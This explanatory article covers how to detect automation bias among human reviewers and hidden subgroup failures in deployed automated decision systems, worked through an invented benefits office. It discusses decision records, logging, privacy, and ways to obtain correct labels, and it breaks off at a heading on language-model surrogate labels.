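# Detecting automation bias and hidden subgroup failures in deployed automated decision systems

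## How reviewed automated decisions work, and two ways they fail unseen

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about individual cases. Benefits agencies use these systems to assess claims, lenders to approve credit, hospitals to support diagnosis, and employers to screen job applicants. Some learn patterns from past data (machine learning), while others apply fixed rules written by people. Often the software only recommends a decision, which a reviewer then accepts or changes.

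The software can do badly on one kind of case while doing well on the rest, and the reviewers can stop checking its recommendations. An organisation that watches only aggregate metrics (single performance figures for all cases, such as the share of decisions that are right) may notice neither problem. The two problems also make each other worse. Careful reviewers would catch many of the errors on the difficult kind of case, but they have little reason to stay careful when the software is right nearly all the time.

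Methods for detecting either problem in a deployed system are not well settled. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quote practitioners who repeatedly call for guidance on how to monitor AI after launch. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and found that model performance and drift (change over time in the data a system receives) get far more attention, and have more mature tools, than fairness and other aspects of responsible use.

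### The path of one case

Take an invented benefits office that decides 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them from self-employed people. Its caseworkers are the reviewers, and they review every recommendation. A claim goes through the office like this:

1. The claimant fills in a form and uploads evidence such as payslips, bank statements and a tenancy agreement. The office may add data from other agencies, for instance tax records.
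2. A document-reading component turns the uploaded files into fields: employer, monthly income, dates. Payslips have these in fairly predictable places. A self-employed person's invoices and accounts often don't.
3. A scoring model, which learned from past claims, takes the fields and produces a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the claimant is entitled.
4. Rules written from the legislation apply on top. Savings above a legal limit, say, rule a claim out whatever its score.
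5. A threshold turns the score into a recommendation: "grant" at 0.60 or above, "refuse" below.
6. A caseworker opens the case, sees the recommendation with some or all of the evidence, and decides. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override.
7. The claimant receives the decision. Some people appeal against a refusal and win. Hardly anyone appeals against a grant, so a wrong grant may surface in an audit years later or not at all.

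Other systems have different parts, and some have no scoring model. In all of them, the model is one component among several, as Naveed and colleagues stress, and problems can start in any component. If the document reader drops a zero from somebody's income, the scoring model can work as designed and still produce a useless score. Problems can also come from outside the system. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, where the inputs move away from the training data (for example, when more claimants start to live on platform work), from concept drift, where the relation between inputs and right answers changes, as it would after a change in the law.

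By the time the caseworker opens the file at step 6, the software has already decided a good deal. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that a recommendation often rests on a series of intermediate steps and decisions inside the system. The monthly income on the caseworker's screen, for example, may itself be an output of the document reader. A caseworker who finds that the recommendation agrees with that figure has only checked the software against itself. To check the figure, the caseworker would have to open the original document.

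An automated system may have no mechanism for passing unusual cases to a person with a warning, even when its own uncertainty is high. The EDPS therefore lists the expectation that it will do so among the flawed assumptions about oversight. Its example is a welfare system that reads claimants' documents, which should alert an operator when income records conflict with the declared income or when a claimant has no documents showing hardship. Unless someone has built that alert, these claims look like all the others in the queue.

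### Counting errors

A recommendation is wrong when it differs from the label, the answer that counts as correct for that case. Naveed and colleagues note that labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so monitoring teams track drift in the inputs or predictions instead. But suppose someone knew the label for each of 1,000 claims. The counts below are invented to show the arithmetic.

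| Score | Recommendation | Claims | Average score | Entitled | Not entitled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | grant | 600 | 0.98 | 588 | 12 |
| 0.60 to 0.89 | grant | 100 | 0.80 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.20 to 0.59 | refuse | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.00 to 0.19 | refuse | 200 | 0.06 | 12 | 188 |
| All | | 1,000 | | 700 | 300 |

The error rate is the share of all recommendations that are wrong. Here the system recommends "grant" for 42 people who are not entitled (12 + 30) and "refuse" for 42 who are (30 + 12), so 84 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, or 8.4%.

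If "grant" counts as the positive answer, the 42 wrong grants are false positives and the 42 wrong refusals are false negatives. In a fraud-detection system, the positive answer would normally be the fraud flag, so a person harmed by a wrong flag would be a false positive. Comparing two systems therefore requires knowing which answer each one counts as positive. The counts here are equal, but the rates differ because they have different denominators. The false positive rate is 42 out of the 300 people who are not entitled, or 14%. The false negative rate is 42 out of the 700 who are, or 6%.

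Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. If it rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the 100 claims in the second row change from "grant" to "refuse". False positives fall from 42 to 12, false negatives rise from 42 to 112, and the overall error rate rises to 12.4%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to refuse somebody who needs the money compared with paying somebody who has no right to it, which error rates don't measure.

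Scores are well calibrated when they match actual outcomes, so about 30% of the claims that score about 0.30 should turn out to be good. Three rows of the table pass this test. The second fails because its average score is 0.80 but only 70 of its 100 claimants are entitled. The EDPS recommends showing operators a confidence score so that they can judge how far to rely on an output. Scores like those in the second row would mislead them, since a caseworker who sees 0.80 would expect 80% of such claims to be good when only 70% are.

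All of these measures can be calculated for both recommendations and final decisions, and the difference between the two shows the effect of the review. If reviewers correct 63 of the 84 wrong recommendations and introduce no new errors, the error rate drops from 8.4% to 2.1%. Their catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that they correct, is then 75%, and an office that doesn't measure this rate can only guess how much its review helps.

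### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output, or the absence of an alert, without weighing the evidence against it. It can cause two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as when a caseworker accepts a "refuse" recommendation although the bank statement in the file shows that the claimant qualifies. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, a caseworker who would have spotted a duplicate payslip for the same week in a paper file misses it because the software raised no query.

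The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Airlines and regulators had introduced cockpit computers largely to reduce human error, and the computers' role had grown from flying the plane to planning routes and detecting faults. In *Automation*, the final report of a research project for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka argued that such aids may do more to create new types of human error than to remove it.

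One of Skitka's experiments measured omission errors among eighty undergraduates doing a simulated flying task. They kept a target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and its users knew that it could fail and that their gauges and map never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. So the lapses came from having the aid rather than from general inattention.

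Underestimating the aid did not protect the students much either. The aid announced 94% of events, and the students who used it relied on it even though they put the figure at about 81%. Those who made more errors tended to think that the aid improved their accuracy and had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. These are correlations in a small group of students, though, and a button-pressing task differs from reading a benefits claim.

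Professionals also make both kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass" cockpits (those with electronic displays) fly scenarios that offered chances for each. Trying to make some pilots more accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and err less, but this finding came from an after-the-fact analysis and may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. For anyone who runs a review process, the most useful result is probably that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. Reviewers' own reports that they checked are therefore weak evidence that they did.

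Researchers long treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means paying less attention to a machine that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that brings the two together, links complacency to situations where other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A caseworker with a long queue and a ringing phone is in roughly that position.

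Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, treat automation bias as a risk that persists with new AI tools. They define it as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and they cite the older findings on both forms alongside newer ones from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The effect of effort is a concern for offices where accepting a recommendation takes one click but overriding it takes a written justification. Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and that long-term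 evidence and data on real use are lacking, so an organisation cannot rely on published figures to know how strong the bias is among its own reviewers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* entry, the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the systems give information or recommendations for human decisions. This is a modest requirement, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still show it.

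The EDPS goes further than the Act's wording on how much human sign-off counts. It considers a process in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it says the organisation should presume that this is happening and design its oversight accordingly. One of its cases is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision and frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show that the process was in effect automated, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was often right.

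A reviewer might let a bad recommendation stand for reasons other than automation bias. The EDPS mentions lack of authority and fear of the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so training the group to resist automation bias would not have helped.

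### Subgroup failures

A subgroup failure is markedly worse performance on one group of cases than on the rest. Naveed and colleagues describe the most discussed kind, in which predictions are unfair to people of a certain gender, age or race. But the group may instead be people whose income comes from invoices, or people who photographed their documents in bad light. Models tend to do well on data similar to their training data, which may include very few cases from a small group with unusual paperwork.

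A cohort is a set of cases that share a recorded attribute, such as region, age band or type of income, so an office can measure any cohort it thinks to check. A hidden subgroup is a group with poor performance that no recorded attribute identifies. If the office does not record how documents reach it, the badly lit photographs are a hidden subgroup, and no breakdown by region or age will isolate them.

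An average can hide either kind of failure because a small group has little weight in it. Self-employed people make one in twenty claims at the benefits office, so even a steep fall in accuracy on their claims barely changes the overall figure, and a slight gain on the other claims can cancel it.

In Skitka's flying task, students with an automated aid were more accurate on average but did much worse on one kind of event. Over all 100 events, they were right 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for students without the aid. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, Skitka reports 65% accuracy with the aid and 97% without it, though the aided students' mean of 2.44 misses in six works out to about 59%. Skitka could see this difference only because she had planted the six events and knew which they were, whereas someone running a live system has no such list.

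An overall rate can hide differences in reviewers' behaviour in the same way. Caseworkers might carefully check the payslip cases, which take a minute each, and approve the difficult accounts with little scrutiny. Their approval rate, the share of recommendations that they accept unchanged, would be the same as if they had spread their attention evenly.

### The benefits office, month 1 and month 4

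The invented office upgraded its document-reading component between month 1 and month 4, so it has a reason to look for both problems. In each of those two months, it received 10,000 claims, 500 of them from self-employed people, and caseworkers reviewed every recommendation.

The manager wants to know whether decisions were worse in month 4 than in month 1, and for whom. If the new component misreads accounts and invoices, the errors would mainly affect the 500 self-employed claimants, and caseworkers would see income figures that look ordinary. Caseworkers may also be opening fewer of the original documents by month 4, after three more months of mostly sound recommendations. Either change could lead to more wrong decisions for self-employed claimants, but the first would call for repairing the software and the second for changing how caseworkers work.

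## What to record for every decision

To answer the manager's question, the office needs to know which income figure the document reader produced for each claim, which version of the reader produced it, and whether the caseworker opened the invoices. It therefore needs a decision record for each claim that stores the inputs, component versions, recommendation, reviewer's actions and outcome. The office has to start keeping these records before it suspects a problem, because by month 4 nobody can reconstruct what a caseworker had on screen in month 1.

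A written procedure is no substitute for these records. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out a record-keeping framework that draws on how English courts review officials' decisions. The framework requires records of what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from manuals and specifications. For example, an office whose guideline tells caseworkers to open every invoice still needs to know how often they do.

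### A filled-in record

This invented record covers one self-employed person's claim in month 4. The upgraded document reader uses a language model from an outside vendor, so it has a prompt (the written instructions sent to the model with each document).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 4-07315, first decision |
| Form | self-employed; declared income €1,150 a month; savings €900 |
| Files | three invoices, three payment reminders, tenancy agreement |
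| Outside data | tax office: €13,600 last year, fetched the night before |
| Extracted fields | income €2,300 a month; reader's confidence 0.93 |
| Versions | document reader 2.0, prompt 7, vendor model (vendor gives no version number); scoring model 5.2, training data set 5; rules 12; threshold 0.60; rent table for month 3 |
| Recommendation | refuse; score 0.41 |
| Display | "Refuse" in red, income €2,300; no score; files behind a link |
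| Interface and guideline | screen version 7.1; caseworker guideline, 4th edition |
| Reviewer | R-27 |
| Times | opened 11:52:10; decided 12:41:30; screen locked from 11:54:00 to 12:40:20; not part of a batch |
| Evidence opened | tenancy agreement, 25 seconds; no invoices or reminders |
| Final decision | refuse; reason code "income too high" |
| Linked entry, month 6 | appeal succeeded; income corrected to €1,150 |

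The claimant had uploaded each invoice with a payment reminder for the same sum, and the document reader added the two together. The caseworker saw €2,300, looked at the tenancy agreement and refused the claim. The document reader made the error and the caseworker did not catch it, but it would take many such records to show whether either failure is common.

### Inputs as they stood at decision time

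Many customer databases hold only the latest value of each field. If this claimant takes a salaried job in month 5 and a clerk changes "self-employed" to "employee", anyone who looks up the income type in month 6 will count this wrong refusal among employees, and the error rate for self-employed people will look lower than it was. Reviewers also won't be able to tell whether a recommendation was wrong from the start or only looks wrong because the facts have changed. Copying the values into the record at the time of the decision prevents both problems, as does a database that keeps every old value with its dates.

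Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a standard format that records each input's value, the system that supplied it and that system's version at the time. The format also accepts a hash in place of the value. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data changes, so it can prove that a stored copy is genuine. But replay (running stored cases again through chosen component versions) needs the values themselves, and a hash can't restore a value the office has discarded.

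The office should also keep the original files, since only someone who looks at the invoices can see that the reader doubled the sum. It should keep the extracted figure too, because it may not be able to reproduce it. Rao and colleagues note that an AI agent may give different results when a user sets it the same task twice. A reader built on a language model can do the same.

### Versions of every component

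The office and its vendor can change the parts behind a recommendation one at a time, and the threshold is easy to forget when recording them. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model that can answer yes, no or "to be decided". The record of each prediction includes the threshold, because the score alone doesn't show which policy applied. Operators can move the threshold without retraining the model, for instance to send more cases to people during an audit. At the benefits office, a score of 0.70 means "grant" with the threshold at 0.60 and "refuse" at 0.90. If the file held only the model version, the score and the final refusal, an analyst couldn't tell whether the software recommended that refusal or a caseworker overrode a "grant".

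Other versions matter for different reasons:

- The prompt. One changed sentence can alter which of several figures the reader returns as income, while the model stays the same.
- The rules and reference data, such as the rent table. A correct refusal under the old income limit doesn't become an error when the limit goes up.
- The training data. With this version, the office can check how many self-employed people the scoring model learned from. It can also keep those claims out of later tests, since a model usually does better on cases that it has learned from.

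Version labels such as "5.2" only work if people remember to change them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes systems that instead identify components by hashes of their contents. One such system hashes the data sets, preprocessing code, settings and trained model and combines the results into a single value, so an undocumented change to any of them produces a mismatch. Solozobov's format includes a hash of the settings in force and an identifier for the deployment. When an office tries a new version on some of its claims first, analysts can use the deployment identifier to compare the two versions in the same week.

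The office can't hash a model that runs on a vendor's computers, because it never has the file. If the vendor updates the model under the same name, claims from before and after the update have the same value in this field, so the office can't separate them later. Attendees at workshops that Rao and colleagues ran found it hard to adapt to vendors' rapid releases.

Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations buying a system to make sure they can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. In the contract, the office could also ask for a fixed version and notice of changes. It could run the same 50 test documents through the reader every night and store the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would show roughly when the supplier updated the reader. Since the answers may vary a little even without an update, the office would need to run each document several times to learn how much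 variation is normal.

### What the reviewer saw and did

The basic monitoring set-up that Naveed and colleagues describe records a model's inputs and predictions and calculates metrics from them, but it records nothing about the caseworker.

The decision record needs the recommendation as displayed, because the caseworker on this claim reacted to a red "Refuse" and never saw the score. Cobbe and colleagues also want organisations to record what information users get and how the system presents it. The record needs the interface version too, because a change to the screen can affect decisions. Suppose a redesign in month 3 put the invoices behind a link, so fewer caseworkers opened them in month 4. An office that had recorded reader versions but no screen versions would probably blame the new reader for all the extra errors. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an incomplete record can suggest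 that a problem lies in the wrong place. The record also needs the guideline edition, because a new edition may change which business expenses count, and therefore which decision is right.

Reviewers' own reports of what they checked are weak evidence, so the office also needs a log of the files they open. Opening a file doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, but leaving it unopened is stronger evidence that a check was skipped. The exceptions are when the caseworker saw the same document on paper or settled the point by phone.

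Solozobov's format is carefully designed but can still miss automation bias, because the bias occurs in acceptances and the format requires less information about those. When a reviewer overrides the software, the format requires the reviewer's code, the reason and the time. When a reviewer accepts the recommendation, the code and reason are optional and the time field for overrides must stay empty. An office can make the code and reason compulsory within the format by logging each sign-off as a human decision in its own right and linking it to the software's recommendation. It would still have to add the time when the reviewer opened the case. The format's "time to override" starts when the software produces its output, so a claim that waits three days in the queue would appear to have taken three days to decide.

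If reviewers must give reasons only when they override the system, accepting its output is quicker. Bengio and colleagues' evidence on effort suggests that this discourages corrections. A short list of reason codes for both acceptances and overrides would keep the effort about equal.

The office should add appeals and corrections as new entries and leave the original record unchanged. If a clerk changed "refuse" to "grant" after an appeal, the wrong refusal would disappear from the error count. Solozobov's format adds late facts as linked records. It also gives each record a hash that covers both its contents and the previous record's hash, which makes later edits detectable.

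### Idle time and batch approval

Handling time, the time between opening a case and deciding it, can include time away from the case, so it is harder to record well than it looks. For the claim above, it was 49 minutes and 20 seconds, but the caseworker's screen was locked for 46 minutes and 20 seconds of that, probably over lunch, which leaves three minutes of active time. If the caseworker's nine other claims that morning took three minutes each, the average for the ten is 7 minutes 38 seconds with the break and 3 minutes without it.

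It is safer to store the raw events (case opened, file opened, screen locked, decision made) and let analysts try several limits for idle time than to apply one fixed limit. A limit helps identify breaks when the screen isn't locked, but a caseworker reading eight pages of accounts may not touch the keyboard or mouse for more than two minutes. If the office counted any two minutes without input as idle, it would remove time mostly from careful work on self-employed claims and make that work look rushed.

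Working on several cases at once causes a different error. If a caseworker opens ten claims in browser tabs at nine o'clock and decides one every six minutes, the ten handling times add up to five and a half hours, although the work took one. Logging which tab is in front fixes most of this.

Some software also lets a reviewer select 30 claims and approve them with one click. The system may then store a handling time of zero for each claim, or the same few minutes for all of them. Neither figure shows how long the review took, since the reviewer may have spent half an hour on the summaries beforehand or may not have looked at all. The record should have a blank handling time, a batch number and the batch size, so that analysts can count batch approvals separately. Dropping every claim with no handling time might exclude the decisions that had the least scrutiny.

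### Bringing scattered logs together

At the benefits office, the reader's output, the scores, the page views and the final decisions would normally be in four different logs. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier in *NIST AI 800-4*, which NIST published in March 2026. Attendees at its workshops described difficulties with logging across systems whose parts run in separate places. Solozobov surveyed formats for recording automated decisions and found more than 25, none of which covers all four of model output, rules, links between systems and governance information such as overrides. He reports that his own format does, but he used published benchmarks to calculate whether it can cope with real volumes and did not test it in a running system.

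The easiest remedy is for every component to write a shared claim number into its log, with times from one common clock. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that a single record made when the decision goes out must be enough for people to understand it. A single record also helps because separate logs may expire at different times. If the web server deletes its page views after 30 days, an analyst joining the logs in month 4 won't be able to see which files caseworkers opened in month 1.

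Rao and colleagues also identify two gaps concerning the people who use these systems. Telemetry, the data that software collects automatically about its own use, such as page views, is underused, and there is too little research on feedback between people and AI systems. At the benefits office, such feedback would arise if the next scoring model learned from past decisions, since every wrong refusal that a caseworker accepted would become an example to copy. Attendees also asked how to document changes in people's behavior as they keep using a system, which the manager needs to detect.

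These findings come from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The hosts took notes but made no recordings, so the report's quotations are near-verbatim, and two reviewers sorted the statements into themes. The review started from 23 papers and grew through their references and attendees' suggestions. The report is a good catalogue of what practitioners find hard, but it can't show how common each difficulty is. The point about telemetry is based on a single quoted remark. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. It focuses on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider its concepts relevant to other kinds of AI.

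### Privacy of claimants and surveillance of staff

A complete set of decision records would contain detailed information about thousands of people with little money. Cobbe and colleagues point out that leaked records could harm people, especially those who are marginalised or vulnerable, and that law enforcement agencies or surveillance programmes may take an interest in the records. They also argue that recording everything can leave investigators with more material than they can use. They say the information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will need it.

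Solozobov proposes storing personal data as hashes by default. But a monthly income has only a few thousand plausible values, so anyone who sees the hash could hash them all and find the match. Including a secret key in each hash prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. Replaying a decision requires the real values, so the office could keep the files and figures in a restricted store and put only hashes in the decision record. When the retention period ends, it would delete the contents of the store and keep the rest of the record. Cobbe and colleagues add that organisations should log who consults the records.

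Another way to limit the data would be to keep full records for only some claims, and Solozobov offers lighter versions of his format for low-risk or high-volume decisions. That suits systems that make thousands of decisions a second, but at the benefits office, a 10% sample would leave full records of only about 50 self-employed claims a month.

For staff, the sensitive part is the log of which files each caseworker opened and for how long. The office needs reviewer codes because a rise in the approval rate could mean that everyone checks a little less or that two people have stopped checking. But a code such as R-27 does little to hide who the reviewer is. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even when an AI agent's identifier reveals nothing about its user, timestamps and details of activity could help an outsider identify that user. Similarly, a manager with the staff rota could easily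 work out who decided a claim at 12:41.

There is also a practical reason for restraint. Some of the workshop attendees raised Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people come under pressure to meet it. If caseworkers learn that their manager ranks them by time spent on invoices, they can leave invoices open without reading them. None of the checks here need webcam images or the content of keystrokes. For the data it does collect, the office might give the list that links codes to names to someone outside the line of management, tell staff what it records and why, and agree with them that file-level logs will not feed into appraisals. These arrangements make it harder to identify and talk to a caseworker who approves everything, so the office should settle in advance who may look up a name and on what evidence.

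Cohort attributes raise a similar conflict. Checking whether the system does worse for older people or for one ethnic group requires knowing claimants' ages and ethnicity, and in practice logs rarely support such comparisons. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 public software projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Of 5,733 calls to specialised responsible-AI libraries, only 118 (2.1%) concerned fairness, and logging fairness metrics was not current practice. Public code may not resemble what agencies run, and the accompanying survey drew just 22 replies. Nirujan and colleagues report the same gap, but their source is this study. An office that keeps the attributes and outcomes can calculate fairness metrics later, including for a different group, which it can't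 do from a stored metric alone.

The office can keep attributes that play no part in the decision in a separate table that neither the scoring model nor the caseworkers can access. Each row has a random code instead of the claim number, and a third table, controlled by someone else, links the codes to the claim numbers. A small monitoring team joins the tables for analysis and releases only group totals. It leaves out very small groups, since "self-employed, over 60, northern district" might describe one person. The attribute table should record values as they stood on the decision date and treat "not stated" as a separate value, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. Type of income stays in the main record because the caseworker needs it to decide the claim.

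## Finding out whether past decisions were right

Decision records let the office count approvals, overrides and unopened files, but they don't show which decisions were right. To measure errors, the office needs a label for each claim it checks. Getting labels is the hardest part of monitoring because many arrive late or never, and the easiest ones to collect can mislead.

The office also has to settle what "right" means. Suppose a self-employed claimant leaves out a bank statement and the office refuses the claim for lack of evidence. The refusal may be correct on the documents in the file even though the claimant was entitled to the money. Judging the decision by the file is a fairer test of the software and the caseworker, while judging it by the claimant's actual entitlement shows who didn't get money they were entitled to. Both answers are worth storing when they differ.

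### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Some systems predict an event, such as a loan default, that can later serve as the label. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for this label the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, because customers have to notice and report charges they didn't make. For loan defaults it lasts 12 to 36 months, and in medicine it can last years. At the benefits office, a tax assessment might confirm a self-employed person's income a year after the claim.

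Delay also distorts comparisons between months. By month 6, tribunals will have decided more of the appeals from month 1 than from month 4, so month 4 will seem to have fewer errors. The office can correct for this by counting, for both months, only appeals that succeeded within, say, 60 days of the decision. This works as long as people don't start appealing faster or slower.

Other outcomes never appear. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge releases that person. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all cases.

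A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and sees 665 of those borrowers repay. The share of its decisions that were right could be anywhere from 66.5%, if all 300 refused applicants would have repaid, to 96.5%, if all of them would have defaulted. The repayment records can't narrow that range because they cover only the approved applicants.

The lender could observe some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting some losses. A court could hardly release defendants at random, but it could compare judges if cases are assigned to them more or less by chance, because a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have held. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses agreement among experts instead. If nearly every experienced loan officer would refuse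 an application, their agreement might substitute for the missing outcome. In a system with human review, though, the officers may agree only because they all saw the same recommendation.

A recommendation can also change the outcome it predicted. If a bank blocks a stolen card that its software flagged, the thief can't use it, and the flag later looks like a false alarm. A lender that charges more interest to borrowers with poor scores may push some of them into default, which makes the scores look more accurate than they were.

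Benefit decisions are in one respect easier to check than loan decisions, because entitlement depends on the facts and the law on the decision date. An expert can often work out from the documents whether a claimant was entitled, for refusals as well as grants. Rereading a loan application only lets the expert make another prediction about whether the applicant would repay.

### When the reviewer's decision becomes the label

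The benefits office already has the caseworker's final decision on every claim, including refusals. It costs nothing extra and is available the same day. An analyst could easily treat that decision as the correct answer and report how often the software "got it right". The invented figures for the two months show what would happen.

| | Month 1 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
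| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 500 |
| Overrides (all of them corrections) | 450 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations that caseworkers accepted | 50 | 200 |
| Measured accuracy, with the final decision as label | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| True accuracy of the recommendations | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| True accuracy of the final decisions | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 60% |

After the upgrade, the recommendations were no better overall, caseworkers corrected fewer of the wrong ones, and four times as many wrong decisions went out. The manager would still see accuracy rise by 1.5 points and might conclude that the upgrade had worked.

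Measured this way, accuracy is just the approval rate under another name. If *a* is the true accuracy of the recommendations, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of right recommendations that reviewers wrongly override, then

measured accuracy = 1 − (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *w*

With *a* at 0.95 and *w* at zero, caseworkers accept 95.5% of the system's recommendations if they catch 90% of its errors, 97.0% if they catch 60%, and 100% if they catch none.

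A real improvement could produce the same rise. If the upgrade had cut wrong recommendations to 333 while caseworkers still caught 90% of them, there would also have been about 300 overrides and a measured accuracy of 97.0%. The office can't distinguish these two situations using the agreement figure alone, so it needs labels from people the recommendation hasn't influenced.

### Blind re-decision of a random sample

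In a blind re-decision, someone decides a past case again without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. For the benefits office, the procedure could be:

1. Draw 600 claims at random from the month's 10,000 decisions. Include batch approvals and claims already under appeal, since leaving out awkward files would make the results look better.
2. Give the experts the original documents, the form, the outside data as it stood at the time and the rules then in force.
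3. Hide the recommendation, score, final decision, reason code, refusal letter and any appeal. Hide the extracted fields too, because an expert who sees a doubled income of €2,300 may accept it.
4. Have two experts who did not handle the claim decide it separately. They can answer "grant", "refuse" or "can't tell from the file", and they write down the income figure they used.
5. Have a third expert, also blind, settle disagreements. Keep the first two answers.
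6. Only then compare the result with the recommendation and the final decision. If it reveals a wrong refusal, reopen the claim.

Experts will disagree, even with the same written criteria. Nirujan and colleagues report that two of the researchers who conducted the review of 44 studies on responsible AI had a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 in the first stage of screening papers and 0.28 in the second. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It equals (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. If the benefits experts each grant 70% of claims, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they agree on 92%, kappa is 0.81.

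The first two experts still disagree on 48 of the 600 claims, while the software is wrong on only about 30. Some of the apparent software errors will therefore be claims on which competent people differ. The office could report accuracy both for all 600 claims and for the 552 on which the first two experts agreed. If most of the disputed claims come from self-employed people, the guideline on business income may need rewriting before anyone blames the software.

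Using a single expert is cheaper but adds errors to the labels. If the expert is right 96% of the time, the software is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only 91.4% of claims (0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04). If they tend to make the same mistakes, for instance on blurred photographs, they will agree more often, and the software may even look more accurate than it is. Claims marked "can't tell" need their own line in the results, because dropping them would probably remove the difficult groups.

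With 600 claims and a true accuracy of 95.0%, the estimate would normally fall between 93.3% and 96.7%, which is just precise enough to distinguish the true accuracy from the 97.0% on the manager's screen. In month 4, the sample would contain about 30 wrong recommendations, of which caseworkers had corrected about 18. That puts the catch rate somewhere between 42% and 78%, and planting errors can give a more precise measurement. Only about 30 of the 600 claims would come from self-employed people, so judging how well the software works for them requires a larger sample of that group.

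At 20 minutes a claim, two experts would need a combined 400 hours a month. Once the office knows how often they disagree, the second expert could review only a random third of the sample. Sending the second expert only the claims on which the first disagreed with the software would bias the results in the software's favour, because nobody would recheck the claims for software errors that the first expert missed.

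Another way to save time is to check the claims that look most likely to be wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses labelling the cases where a model is least certain, since it often does worst on them. This finds more errors per hour, but the error rate in such a sample is a poor estimate of the overall rate. It also misses mistakes made with high confidence. The reader's confidence in the doubled invoices was 0.93, so a search for low-confidence readings would have missed that claim. The office could run a targeted search alongside the random sample but should not replace the sample with it.

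### Appeals

A successful appeal is valuable evidence because someone has examined the case closely and usually written down what went wrong. Claimants have often added documents that the original file lacked. The office gets this information for free, and can look for repeated reasons, such as "income counted twice", and trace them to a component of the system.

Appeals, however, are a badly skewed measure of accuracy. They reveal almost none of the wrong grants, and the wrongly refused people who appeal tend to be those who understand the letter, have time and can find help. Suppose 40 of every 100 wrongly refused people appeal and win in a district with a free advice centre, while 10 of every 100 do so in another district. If both districts had the same error rate, the first would show four times as many successful appeals, and an analyst comparing the two might send help to the wrong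 one.

The blind sample can help correct for this. If the experts find 100 wrong refusals over a year and 25 of those claimants had already appealed, about a quarter of wrong refusals lead to an appeal. The office should count the appeals before it reopens the claims, because a claimant who has received the money has no reason to appeal.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the recommendation was wrong given the information on file at the time, because the tribunal may have relied on a document that arrived later. An appeal panel that reads the first decision before forming its own view may lean towards it, so a failed appeal is weaker evidence that the decision was right than a blind re-decision that reaches the same result.

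### Surrogate labels from a language model

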